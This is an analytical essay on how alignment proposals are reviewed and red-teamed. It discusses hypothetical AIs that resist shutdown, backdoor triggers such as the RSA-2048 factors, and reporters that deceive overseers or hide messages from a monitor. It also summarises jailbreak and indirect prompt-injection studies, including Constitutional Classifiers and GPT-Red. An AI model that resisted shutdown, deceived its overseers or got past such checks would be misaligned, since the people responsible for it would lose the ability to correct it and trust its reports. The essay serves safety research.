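*Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Yudkowsky, 2016) applies the same idea in a thought experiment. Suppose the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If its code would then lead to disaster, only the AI's ignorance and weakness were preventing it, and the developers should have written different code. The AI can pass by using its unlimited power well or by failing safely, for example by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself.

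Yudkowsky compares this with NASA finding that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, NASA's engineers would call it a major bug, and probably a sign that the program was handling some more general case wrongly.

The test favours some designs over others. Programmers who plan to pause an AI when they see a sudden gain in capability are assuming that they can react in time. An AI that detects such gains itself, and waits for approval before using them, doesn't depend on that assumption. A list of forbidden plans becomes less adequate with every new option the AI discovers, whereas an AI restricted to a narrow list of approved plans would not use the new options.

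In the two-searcher model, the test makes the adversary's budget unlimited. The worst-case risk is then close to 100% however long the reviewers work, so no finite amount of effort can pass it. But the model has so far assumed that the adversary always searches. If it searches only with probability *s*, the risk becomes

*s* × (e^(−*rT*) − e^(−(1+*k*)*rT*))

and can't exceed *s*, whatever the adversary's budget. In the example where 30,000 agents searched for a day, the worst-case risk was about 93%. If there were only a 5% chance that the agents would search at all, it would fall to 4.7%. To get the same reduction through effort alone, the reviewers would have to do about 550 times as much work. Preventing the search is clearly worth a lot, if reviewers can find good grounds for a low value of *s*.

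### An avoidable mistake

Christiano shares some of this attitude. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he writes that if his code were searching for ingenious ways to kill him, something would have gone extremely wrong "in a way that feels preventable." He thinks such a search would come from a mistake in design, and he compares it to unzipping a malicious file and finding that the computer now logs every keystroke and sends the log to a remote server. Careless code may well allow that, but programmers should be able to rule it out by writing the code properly, however compression works.

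One commenter objected that the hostile search is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody can yet sketch code that avoids it. Another pointed out that most possible bridges would also fall down, yet anyone could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. The reply was that this bet depends on people knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

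Christiano accepted that the failure might be the default unless developers take extensive countermeasures. He wrote that few failures are so clearly different from what the designer wants that one can hope to avoid them even in the worst case, but that this clear difference doesn't make them easy to avoid. His intuition is a reason to keep looking for a design without the search, but reviewers can't use it to determine whether a given proposal is such a design.

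### Turner's objection to robust graders

Alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that a common way of setting up the problem creates the adversary. Many proposals pair an actor, which produces plans, with a grader, which scores them, and try to make the actor want the highest possible score. In his view, such an actor has a reason to search for plans that the grader overrates. If the score is the number of diamonds an extremely smart person thinks a plan will produce, the actor cares about that person's opinion rather than about diamonds. The grader could withstand the search only if it had no exploitable error on any plan the actor could think of. Turner considers building such a grader extremely hard, unnatural and unnecessary.

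He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard, but then he benefits from anything that would fool her. She could instead make him care about working hard itself. He can still make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for ways to fool himself. If he notices that talking about video games before class will distract him later, he walks away from the conversation.

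The first boy searches for plans that raise a score, whereas the second boy's values guide his search. Turner therefore thinks values can be imperfect without being dangerous. Someone who loves candy doesn't need a flawless definition of it, and would still love it after losing a few of the habits that make up that love.

A critic replied that Turner had only moved the difficulty. The mother still has to produce the second boy, and she might instead get one who values challenging work and whose grades fall as he enrols in harder and harder courses. Developers who reward an AI for making diamonds might accidentally reward it for a picture of diamonds, and so teach it to value pictures. That AI would never try to fool itself, but it would pursue the wrong goal with all its ability, and it might well search for ways around anyone who obstructed it.

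Turner agrees that an AI's values have to be fairly good, and that an AI guided by values can still make serious mistakes. But he expects an intelligent system to avoid errors in its own judgement when it can, instead of searching for them. This seems right about a system that already has good values. The same tendency offers little protection from a system with wrong values, because that system will guard them just as carefully.

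The argument also concerns only the finished system's goals. Optimization pressure during training can still favour behaviour that fools the grader, whatever the model's goals are at the time, so reviewers who accept Turner's view still have to match the search effort of the training run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved more like the first boy than the second, since they put much of their effort into fooling a scorer, though under unusual conditions.

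### Assuming what the review was meant to establish

The first alternative is circular if reviewers use it as a reason to stop reviewing. Reviewers attack a proposal because they don't know whether it produces an aligned system. If they ignore its loopholes because an aligned system wouldn't look for any, they have assumed that the proposal works, which sets *s* to zero in the formula above before they have done any work. A broken proposal could pass as easily as a sound one, because its authors will also expect a system that doesn't look for loopholes.

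The best reply is that reviewers don't have to assume the search is absent. They can examine how it could arise, and there seem to be at least four ways:

- The design may call for it, as when an actor tries to get the highest possible score from a grader.
- Training may reward it, as when a model repeatedly earns high scores through exploits and learns to look for more.
- Training may give the system a goal slightly different from the intended one, which it then has a reason to defend.
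- An ordinary task may lead to it, because being switched off or restricted would get in the way.

This avoids the circularity and gives reviewers a more manageable job, because they don't have to predict what a superhuman system would find if it searched. They can find the first route by reading the proposal. The second and third depend on what is sampled and rewarded during training, so the relevant adversary is a training run, whose episodes developers can count.

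The fourth route is harder to close. *Non-Adversarial Principle* acknowledges that many searches people want contain smaller searches they don't want. A smart enough AI that looks for any way to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being shut down, which is the same patch-resistant problem as in Yudkowsky's shutdown example. The article calls how to implement the principle "a major open problem". Reviewers who took this approach today would know what to check for, but they might have no capable design that passes.

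Reviewers could also miss a fifth route that nobody has thought of, and failing to find one would itself be a null result. Even so, there are probably far fewer ways for a hostile search to start than strategies it could find. A person can understand why an AI that fetches coffee might resist shutdown without being able to predict how. In the two-searcher model, reviewers may be able to identify what would start a hostile search even when they can't find the strategies it would produce.

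### Estimating catastrophe from a model's weights

The other alternative is to calculate how often a model would fail instead of searching for failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a model's weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one ARC researcher's own view of the plan, not the organisation's.

Random samples rarely reveal failures as uncommon as the one-in-a-million exploit, so ARC wants an estimate that is informative even if nobody has a single example of the model failing. Its plan has four steps:

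1. Watch the model's training and identify structure as training adds it to the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a program that estimates the model's behaviour.
3. Give the program a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

ARC calls this kind of estimate *mechanistic*. ARC has no precise definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, a low error rate on 100 random inputs doesn't justify concluding that the average error rate is low.

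The researcher gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, so the scores sum to 40. The sampling estimate is then 40/1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

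A mechanistic estimate starts with a reason to expect a particular answer. If half of all numbers score +1, and knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's, the average should be about zero. The 1,000 known scores add only their own sum to the total, so the estimate becomes 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

This estimate could be badly wrong if either assumption is false. Mathematicians have proved the first but not the second. ARC is betting that whenever such an estimate fails, it fails for a structural reason that a better estimate could take into account.

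### How far the plan has got

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the claim that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator performs at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture. ARC has been working on it for about a year, mostly by looking for good estimators for one kind of computation at a time.

One of its best results is for the multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network. The algorithm uses the network's weights to estimate its average output on random, normally distributed inputs. It does this by calculating the mean, spread and finer statistics of each layer's signals from those of the layer before. For a given average error, it is more efficient than sampling.

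However, the guarantee holds only on average over networks with random weights. Deployed networks have been trained, which produces very unusual weights, and a model that had learned to deceive its developers could be far from the average case. The rest of the plan is meant to close this gap, but it is much less advanced.

| What the plan needs | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Estimators for random networks | An algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons; others, such as transformers, still need work |
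| Ways to find and use structure in trained weights | No non-trivial problem that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Very little concrete work, though ARC now has definite technical questions to answer |
| A definition of the behaviour to reward | Very little recent thought; the researcher considers it the most neglected part |
| A way to detect good results reached for the wrong reasons (optional) | No precise mathematical statement; mostly on hold |

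The researcher writes that good toy examples for the second row would be a huge win and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

Finding structure may be impossible if reviewers see only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone with realistic computing power would learn nothing from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. Ordinary analysis would fail on weights scrambled this way. ARC therefore wants to watch the structure form during training, which requires much more access than most outside red teams get.

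The fourth step also brings back an adversary. Once developers train a model to lower its estimated risk, the estimator becomes a grader, and training will favour any weights whose risk the estimator underestimates. ARC knows this and wants an estimator that can withstand such pressure. But Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader that withstands a capable actor, and an estimator that reads weights may face a version of the same problem. Developers could avoid some of the pressure by using the estimate only as a final test. But if they kept retraining until a model passed, they would again be selecting for errors in the estimate, though more slowly.

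### What security proofs leave out

ARC's estimates would not be proofs, because they chain together approximations that may have no rigorous justification. Even a real proof might not settle the matter. In a comment on *My research methodology*, Wei Dai said that cryptographers' long experience with security proofs had made him much more pessimistic about alignment, and asked why it had not had the same effect on Christiano.

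A security proof shows that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, given a mathematical model of the system and of what an attacker can do. Real attackers don't have to stay within the model. Christiano expected that for almost any practical system with a supposed proof of security, a layperson with a theoretical background, such as himself, could quickly describe attacks that the proof doesn't exclude.

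He suggested SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test case. A paper proves SSH secure in a theoretical model, and the question was how well that model matches a modern implementation. He listed four possibilities: the proof has no material weakness, people already know of one, an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort, or an expert could find one with significant effort. After skimming the paper, he guessed, without naming an attack, that people already knew of a weakness and that its authors were probably aware of attacks their model didn't cover. If not, he thought a layperson could probably find one.

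Wei Dai and Christiano drew different lessons from such gaps. Christiano didn't think people expected security proofs to rule out every attack, and he had written proofs that ruled out large classes of attack without trying to cover the rest. He also thought practical systems usually fail in ways a sufficiently paranoid theorist would have anticipated, and that the gaps remain because people don't care enough about security to close them. On this view, failures of proven systems show how little effort went into checking the model. He said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where the analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

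Christiano also doubted that the two fields are similar enough for the comparison to support strong conclusions. Cryptographers have to accept that attackers exist, while alignment researchers are partly trying to avoid creating one. So a proof about alignment might only have to show that training doesn't produce a hostile search, which could be easier than showing that a hostile search would fail.

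The history of cryptography offers some encouragement. According to Christiano, modern cryptographers began by telling stories about how someone could learn something about a secret, much as he tells failure stories about alignment proposals. These stories gradually led to exact definitions of security that cryptographers could use in proofs. Alignment researchers are still far from that stage. ARC's plan, for example, lacks a definition of good behaviour.

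### Who reviews the assumptions?

A proof shifts the review to its assumptions. Reviewers have to check that the model matches the real system, that the definition of failure covers the failures people care about, and that the reasoning contains no mistake. Each check ends after limited effort. If reviewers write a second argument to support an assumption, that argument will have assumptions too, and at some point they have to accept something because they looked hard and found nothing wrong with it.

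In ARC's plan, for example, the estimator relies on advice about the structure in a model's weights, and its estimate could be far too low if the advice leaves out something important. Without advice about the 2024 trigger in Hubinger and colleagues' coding models, the estimator might treat the security flaws in their code as negligibly rare. Reviewers can compare its predictions with behaviour that is common enough to sample, and a large mismatch would show that the advice is missing some structure. They couldn't check rare behaviour this way, and would have to rely on having watched training closely and found no further structure.

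The regress isn't fatal, because an effort-bounded rule doesn't require certainty. The test is whether the remaining search is easier than the original one. In the earlier illustration, unlimited searching by the same people could not reduce the chance of a flaw below 12.5%. If they also have a proof that rules out 80% of the flaws their search can't reach, and its assumptions hold, the floor falls to about 3%.

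Suppose the proof has five assumptions, each with a 2% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is at most 10%. If a single false assumption made the proof worthless, the floor would still be only about 4%. Even with a 50% chance that the proof is worthless, the floor would be about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an uncertain proof can still be useful, because it covers some flaws that its reviewers could never have found.

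It also narrows what reviewers have to search. Five written assumptions are much less to examine than everything a system might do in the world, and different specialists can attack different ones. When a new attack appears, reviewers can trace which assumption it violates and which other results depend on that assumption. Christiano's list of tests includes relaxing the assumptions to see how the system could then fail.

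The benefit disappears if an assumption is as hard to check as the conclusion. In the extreme case, a proof could assume that the system has no harmful goals and conclude that it will never pursue one, which is circular in the same way as the first alternative. Assumptions about which training code the developers ran are fairly easy to check. It is much harder to check that the model will never receive an input unlike those in the description, because the description has to cover an open world that the model itself may change. Cryptographers study short mathematical objects, which is an easier task, and even they have seen a scheme break after years of expert review.

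## Whether people can find a kind of flaw without finding the exploit

A system searching for a way around a safeguard needs a method that works, but reviewers can reject a proposal as soon as they see that such a method could plausibly exist, even if they could never carry it out. The superhuman-search argument is much stronger if these two tasks are equally hard, and people who disagree about the argument often disagree first about whether they are.

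An *exploit* is a specific method that works, such as an exact input. A *kind of flaw* is a general way for the proposal to fail, which many exploits may share. In Yudkowsky's happiness example, cocaine, a newly invented drug and paid helpers all exploit the same flaw, which is that the developers kept banning methods without changing the goal. A reviewer can see this flaw without knowing the chemistry of the undiscovered drug. Similarly, in Christiano's *My research methodology*, the breaker needs only a plausible story about how the proposal could fail.

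### A trigger nobody can supply

The standard example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two secret primes, which nobody has found, although checking a proposed answer takes only one division. The largest number of this type factored so far has 260 digits, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* The previous record, a 250-digit number factored in 2020, reportedly took several months and tens of thousands of computers.

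Christiano imagines a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and then behaves badly. Developers might try *adversarial training*, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developers train the model on them. This could work on the coding models that inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, because anyone can put that year in a prompt. But no adversary available today can supply the factors of RSA-2048. Someone may publish them one day, perhaps with the help of a quantum computer, and a model still in use could then receive them as input.

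Reviewers can't find the input, but they can describe it briefly as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A reviewer who can read how the model decides what to do could write that description in an afternoon. A reviewer who sees only the model's answers would have no reason to suspect this puzzle rather than any other, so the example depends heavily on how much access the reviewer has to the model.

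Many other triggers would work the same way, because the condition only has to be easier to check than to meet. Some are even harder for reviewers. For example, the trigger might be a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so reviewers couldn't even show that the trigger is possible.

Better estimates of rare behaviour don't necessarily help. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways to estimate how often a model will produce a very unlikely output, which ARC sees as a possible defence against worst-case behaviour. But an estimate needs a stated distribution of inputs, and nobody can write one that gives the right factors a realistic probability. Random guesses at primes of the right size would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts, so an estimate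 could be perfectly accurate for that distribution and still miss a failure that is likely in the real world.

### Training on descriptions

Christiano proposes making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation, called a *pseudo-input*, instead of supplying a complete input. An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and if so, training penalises the model. This is called *relaxed adversarial training*. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful both count as acceptable.

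Christiano wants pseudo-inputs to meet two conditions. A good model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them without much difficulty, and if a model behaves unacceptably on any, the adversary must be able to find one of those easily. The first condition rules out descriptions that are too broad. It allows "an input that contains X" but not "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the second description presupposes that the model fails, so no model could behave acceptably on it.

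Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, with guidance from Christiano. Two of the plans in Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, use it, and probably more. Hubinger replaces the strict rule about descriptions with a probability. For any described situation *α*,

P(unacceptable behaviour in use) ≥ P(*α* occurs in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given *α*)

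The adversary looks for the description with the largest product. Suppose reviewers think there is a 30% chance that someone will publish the factors while the model is in use, and they are 99% sure from reading the model that it would then misbehave. The risk is at least 29.7%, even if a million ordinary test inputs have turned up nothing. A far-fetched description has a small product because the event it describes is very unlikely. A very broad description, such as "an input on which the model misbehaves", is also allowed, but it doesn't help the overseer estimate the risk.

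Hubinger lists four things that must be true for the oversight to succeed:

1. When the overseer judges the risk to be low, it really is low.
2. For every model that is too risky, some description would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Developers can find a capable model that the overseer is confident is safe.

The first requires good judgement about situations the overseer can't create, including how likely they are and what the model would do in them. The second and third are easier than they look because the overseer remains uncertain until it understands the model, so the adversary only has to point to a plausible failure that nobody has ruled out.

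The same caution makes the fourth the hardest, because a safe model whose workings nobody can follow would fail along with the dangerous ones. Hubinger concludes that the scheme is unlikely to work without much better *transparency*, meaning ways to see what a model knows, what it is trying to achieve and which conditions its behaviour depends on. He also wants developers to train models to be easier to understand, since inspecting a finished model may not be enough.

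The overseer also needs AI help. Hubinger has in mind people helped by the model under review, or a version of it, so a bad model could corrupt its own review. He suggests relying on an earlier version that the developers already trust.

Reviewers who can edit a model could also change the check for the factors so that it always succeeds, then watch what the model does. This would let them test for the flaw by experiment again, rather than only describe it. But it could produce false alarms, because a sound model may contain machinery for predicting what a hostile opponent would do, and a careless edit could make that machinery control the model's behaviour. And if training has scrambled the check throughout the weights, reviewers may not know what to edit. They would then understand the kind of flaw but be unable to tell whether this model has it.

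### A counterexample without a program

Written proposals are easier to attack in this way, because reviewers can argue about what training would favour without finding anything in a particular model. Christiano and colleagues' report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) repeatedly makes arguments of this kind.

In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and traps. A *predictor* forecasts what the cameras will show. Developers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's internal state and puts it in human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers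 differ when someone has stolen the diamond and fooled the cameras.

One proposal in the report tries to tell a direct translator from a human simulator by swapping the predictor. A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world, so it should stop working when attached to another. A human simulator needs little more than the predicted video, so it should work with many predictors. Developers could therefore penalise any reporter that gives consistent answers across a wide range of predictors.

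The breaker's reply is a human simulator with one extra step. Before answering, it tests whether its predictor works as expected. If so, it simulates the human. Otherwise it gives inconsistent answers, as a direct translator would, and so avoids the penalty.

Two entrants in a later prize contest suggested repairing the proposal by also penalising reporters that could *easily be turned into* ones that work with many predictors. This would catch the bad reporter, because removing its extra step turns it into one of those. The Alignment Research Center answered that the bad reporter could be scrambled so thoroughly that modifying it was as hard as building a human simulator from scratch. The repaired penalty would then miss it.

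Nobody wrote any of these reporters, and the argument needs only the amount of computation each would use. Suppose direct translation takes 1,000 units of computation and human simulation takes 50. The extra test might raise human simulation to 60, and scrambling might double that to 120. Training that favours solutions using less computation would still favour the bad reporter by a wide margin. These numbers are invented, but any numbers with a large enough gap give the same result, so the breaker doesn't have to specify the program in detail.

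In other cases, the breaker specifies even less of the exploit. The contest rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* told entrants to assume that some sequences of actions tamper with the cameras without looking suspicious to any person, that nothing afterwards need reveal the tampering, and that its early steps may not resemble any tampering people know how to detect. A superhuman system might find such a sequence. The reviewers don't have to, because they have assumed that it exists and asked what the proposal would do about it.

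The rules also describe a way to attack any training scheme. The breaker should imagine a model that deliberately works out how to minimise the training loss, whatever its developers intended. This lets a person reason about an optimizer much cleverer than themselves, because they only have to judge whether a trick would lower the loss, not predict what the trick would be.

Some of the exploits that reviewers imagine this way may be impossible. One family of contest entries proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task. A reporter could cheat by hiding messages to that AI in its choice of words. Entrants blocked this by stripping out the wording and requiring consistent answers. ARC then imagined a reporter that hides its messages in claims nobody can check, such as claims about events on the far side of the moon. ARC acknowledged that this might take too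 much computation to work in more realistic cases, so it treated the attack as resting on a new pessimistic assumption and gave those entries prizes. Reviewers who argue this way will sometimes reject a sound proposal, as they will whenever the bar for a failure story is low.

### 197 entries and a lot of repetition

The contest gives some idea of what happens when many people work on the same problem. It opened in January 2022 with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. An entrant could win $5,000 by proposing a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far, even if a new counterexample broke it. ARC reserved $50,000 for an idea it hadn't considered that was either very promising or took a new insight to break.

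The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round brought 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded no $50,000 prizes, but it gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, at least at a high level, though several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. ARC wrote that it had underestimated "how much convergence there would be". About 90% of the entries fell into a handful of families, each with its own counterexample. This is surprising because ARC had said at the start that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies.

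One explanation is that there are fewer good ideas than ARC thought, and it had already found most of them. Another is that the entrants all started from the same report, with the same worked examples and the same advice about which directions looked promising. They also read one another's comments. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one recipient of an earlier prize estimated that reading a comment by another entrant, Scott Viteri, had roughly doubled their chance of having the winning idea, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. With so much in common, the entrants could converge on similar ideas even if many others were possible.

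The repetition was also among proposals rather than flaws, so it provides little direct evidence about whether ARC had found most of the flaws. ARC didn't treat it as a reason to stop. In a discussion of the results, Mark Xu, who worked there, wrote that several approaches were still viable and put the chance of solving the whole problem at perhaps one in three.

### Estimating what two teams missed

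There is a standard way to turn overlap into a number. Ecologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch suggests what share of the whole population they caught the first time. Reviewers can do the same with flaws. If two teams work separately and find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, the *capture-recapture* estimate of the total is

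*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If the first team found *m* of the second team's *n*₂ flaws, it probably found about the same share of all the flaws. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10.

| Flaws in common | Estimated total | Found by at least one team | Estimated still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 120 | 21 | 99 |

This is useful when the overlap is small. If two competent teams share only two findings, they have good reason to keep looking, which a reviewer who saw only one of the lists might not have realized. The exact estimate means little, though, because with counts this low, one more or one fewer shared flaw changes it by a factor of up to two.

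A large overlap is harder to interpret. The formula assumes that a flaw the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone to find, and teams with the same training will look in the same places first. Suppose a proposal has 100 flaws, ten obvious and 90 obscure, and each team finds an obvious flaw 90% of the time and an obscure one 2% of the time. On average, each team finds about 11 flaws, and the two teams have about eight in common. The formula then gives a total of about 14 flaws, with roughly one still unfound, when about 87 actually remain.

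If the flaws one team tends to find are also the ones the other tends to find, the number of shared findings, *m*, is too large and the estimate is too low, even when both teams are skilled, careful and completely separate. Teams that deliberately divide the work share fewer findings than they would by chance, so the estimate is too high.

Flaws that neither team can find add nothing to *n*₁, *n*₂ or *m*, so the estimate is the same however many there are. A flaw that only one team can find may still appear on that team's list. This is a good reason to choose a second team with different training and tools, even if it is somewhat weaker than the first.

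The estimate also depends on whether the teams count individual exploits or kinds of flaw. If a trained model has a million dangerous inputs and each team finds ten, the two lists will almost certainly not overlap, and the formula will give no finite answer. But those twenty inputs might belong to only three kinds, and both teams might have found all three. A search over kinds can therefore be nearly complete when a search over exploits has hardly begun. However, teams can inflate the overlap by defining kinds broadly, and the convergence "at a high level" that ARC remarks on could be inflated in the same way.

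### What this takes away from the superhuman-search argument

If the future system does more of the same searching, looking for kinds of flaw helps the reviewers a good deal. One kind may cover thousands of exploits, and fixing its cause removes them all. The system must also work out an exploit in detail, while the reviewers only need to describe the flaw. In the earlier comparison, 30,000 agents searching for a day had 75 times the reviewers' budget. If the reviewers could recognise a kind of flaw 75 times as fast as an agent could build an exploit for it, the budgets would be effectively equal. Nobody has measured this advantage, and equal budgets would still leave a worst-case risk of 25%.

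The other reading concerns flaws that the reviewers would never find, and the reply puts some of these within reach. The factors of RSA-2048 are an extreme case, because no living person could find the exploit but the kind of flaw is obvious to anyone who has read the model. In the earlier illustration, unlimited searching could not bring the chance of a flaw below 12.5%. If the reviewers could recognise the kind of flaw in half of the out-of-reach cases, that minimum would fall to 6.7%.

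This gain could disappear if reviewers became too suspicious. If the looser standard also made them reject half of all sound proposals, the chance of a flaw in a proposal that passed would return to 12.5%. Describing kinds of flaw is therefore worth the effort only when a sound proposal has a fair chance of rebutting the description. Christiano's limits on pseudo-inputs are meant to provide that chance.

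The argument still holds when reviewers lack the ideas needed even to describe the flaw. In the air-conditioner example, someone in the tenth century could have said only that some unknown means might cool a house, which applies to every house and gives a builder nothing to fix. Some flaws in alignment proposals may be like this. The examples in this debate can't show how many, because somebody managed to describe each one.

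## What stronger searchers found in things already reviewed

Some evidence about undescribed flaws comes from AI models, software and an encryption scheme that one group reviewed and a different, usually stronger, searcher examined later. None of these is a written alignment proposal, so they bear on the superhuman-search argument only by analogy.

### A second search of about the same size

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a test of a safeguard against *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to give forbidden answers. The safeguard uses separate models to screen users' inputs and the main model's replies. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None of them found a *universal* jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, despite a reward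 of up to $15,000.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic revised it and opened the new version to the public for a week. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

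The second group wasn't obviously more skilled than the first, and it spent only about 1.2 times as many hours. In the two-searcher model, if a flaw of worst-case difficulty survives the first search, a second search of this size has about a 55% chance of finding it. So it isn't surprising that a flaw turned up after two months of finding none, even if the second group was no stronger.

The comparison is limited because the system and the questions changed between the two tests. In the public test, an automated grader also told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The first null result covered only universal jailbreaks, the only kind the bounty counted. Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed by this restriction because a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed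 a worrying gap.

### Weak attackers and strong targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the searcher's strength directly by using different language models as attackers. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to attack. The attackers then used four published methods to try to get answers to 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

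An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its test score. Success against a particular target depended on the gap between the two scores, and it fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. To measure the gap, the researchers converted each score *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's. If *δ* is this difference and *s* is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds, their median trend is

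ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79

Assuming that a person scores 89.8%, the formula predicts that human red teamers would have a success rate of about 31% against an equally capable model, 11% against a model that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%.

The same formula shows that a weak attacker's failure can be little evidence that a model is sound. Suppose the attacker scores 50% and the target 88%. The attacker would succeed on about 1.4% of requests. If the requests were independent, it would fail on all 50 about half the time. An attacker as capable as the target would succeed on 31% of requests and almost certainly succeed at least once. The weak attacker's null result would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, even if a sound model never failed.

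The forecast is less certain for human attackers. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four methods don't cover everything a person might try, and that people apply tricks they learn on one request to others. A general test score is also only a rough measure of how well a model resists attack. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, even against stronger attackers, which the researchers attribute to the models' safety training.

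A large contest with human attackers gives the forecast only weak support. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at *indirect prompt injection* against 13 leading models. In this attack, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. The attackers broke every model, succeeding in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model. More capable models were somewhat harder to break, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. The contest tested a different kind of attack, so it doesn't refute the forecast.

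Successful attacks in the contest accumulated roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that they were running out. Anderson's product with a million bugs would behave the same way. But many of the attacks were variations on a few ideas. One participant contributed 63 versions of a single template, and a reviewer who understood that template would have understood all of them. Together, the 63 attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

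### GPT-Red

Panfilov and colleagues warned that the trend they found might not hold if someone trained a model specifically to attack others. OpenAI's July 2026 post *GPT‑Red* describes such a model. GPT-Red learned by *self-play*, in which an attacker and several defenders train at the same time. The attacker earns reward when it causes a valid failure, and a defender earns reward when it resists and finishes its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

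The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports that the attacker started from GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained this one red-team member with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with people on its own copy of the contest scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The two sides had not made equal efforts, because GPT-5.1 joined the contest late and received fewer attempts than any other model. The post gives the percentages as shares of scenarios, but the paper describes a comparison of average attack success, so it is unclear whether the 13% includes every scenario that at least one person eventually broke. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would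 not consider.

GPT-Red's advantage came partly from trying attacks on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them. GPT-Red, which had trained to work this way, did better still. In a separate experiment, attackers succeeded more often with more attempts. For the same number of attempts, an attacker that learned from each result did better than one that started afresh every time.

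A test on ten data-theft tasks is more useful for deciding when a review should stop. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The test was small, with three runs per model, but a reviewer who had watched only GPT-5.5 would have seen its discoveries level off and might have concluded that few flaws were left.

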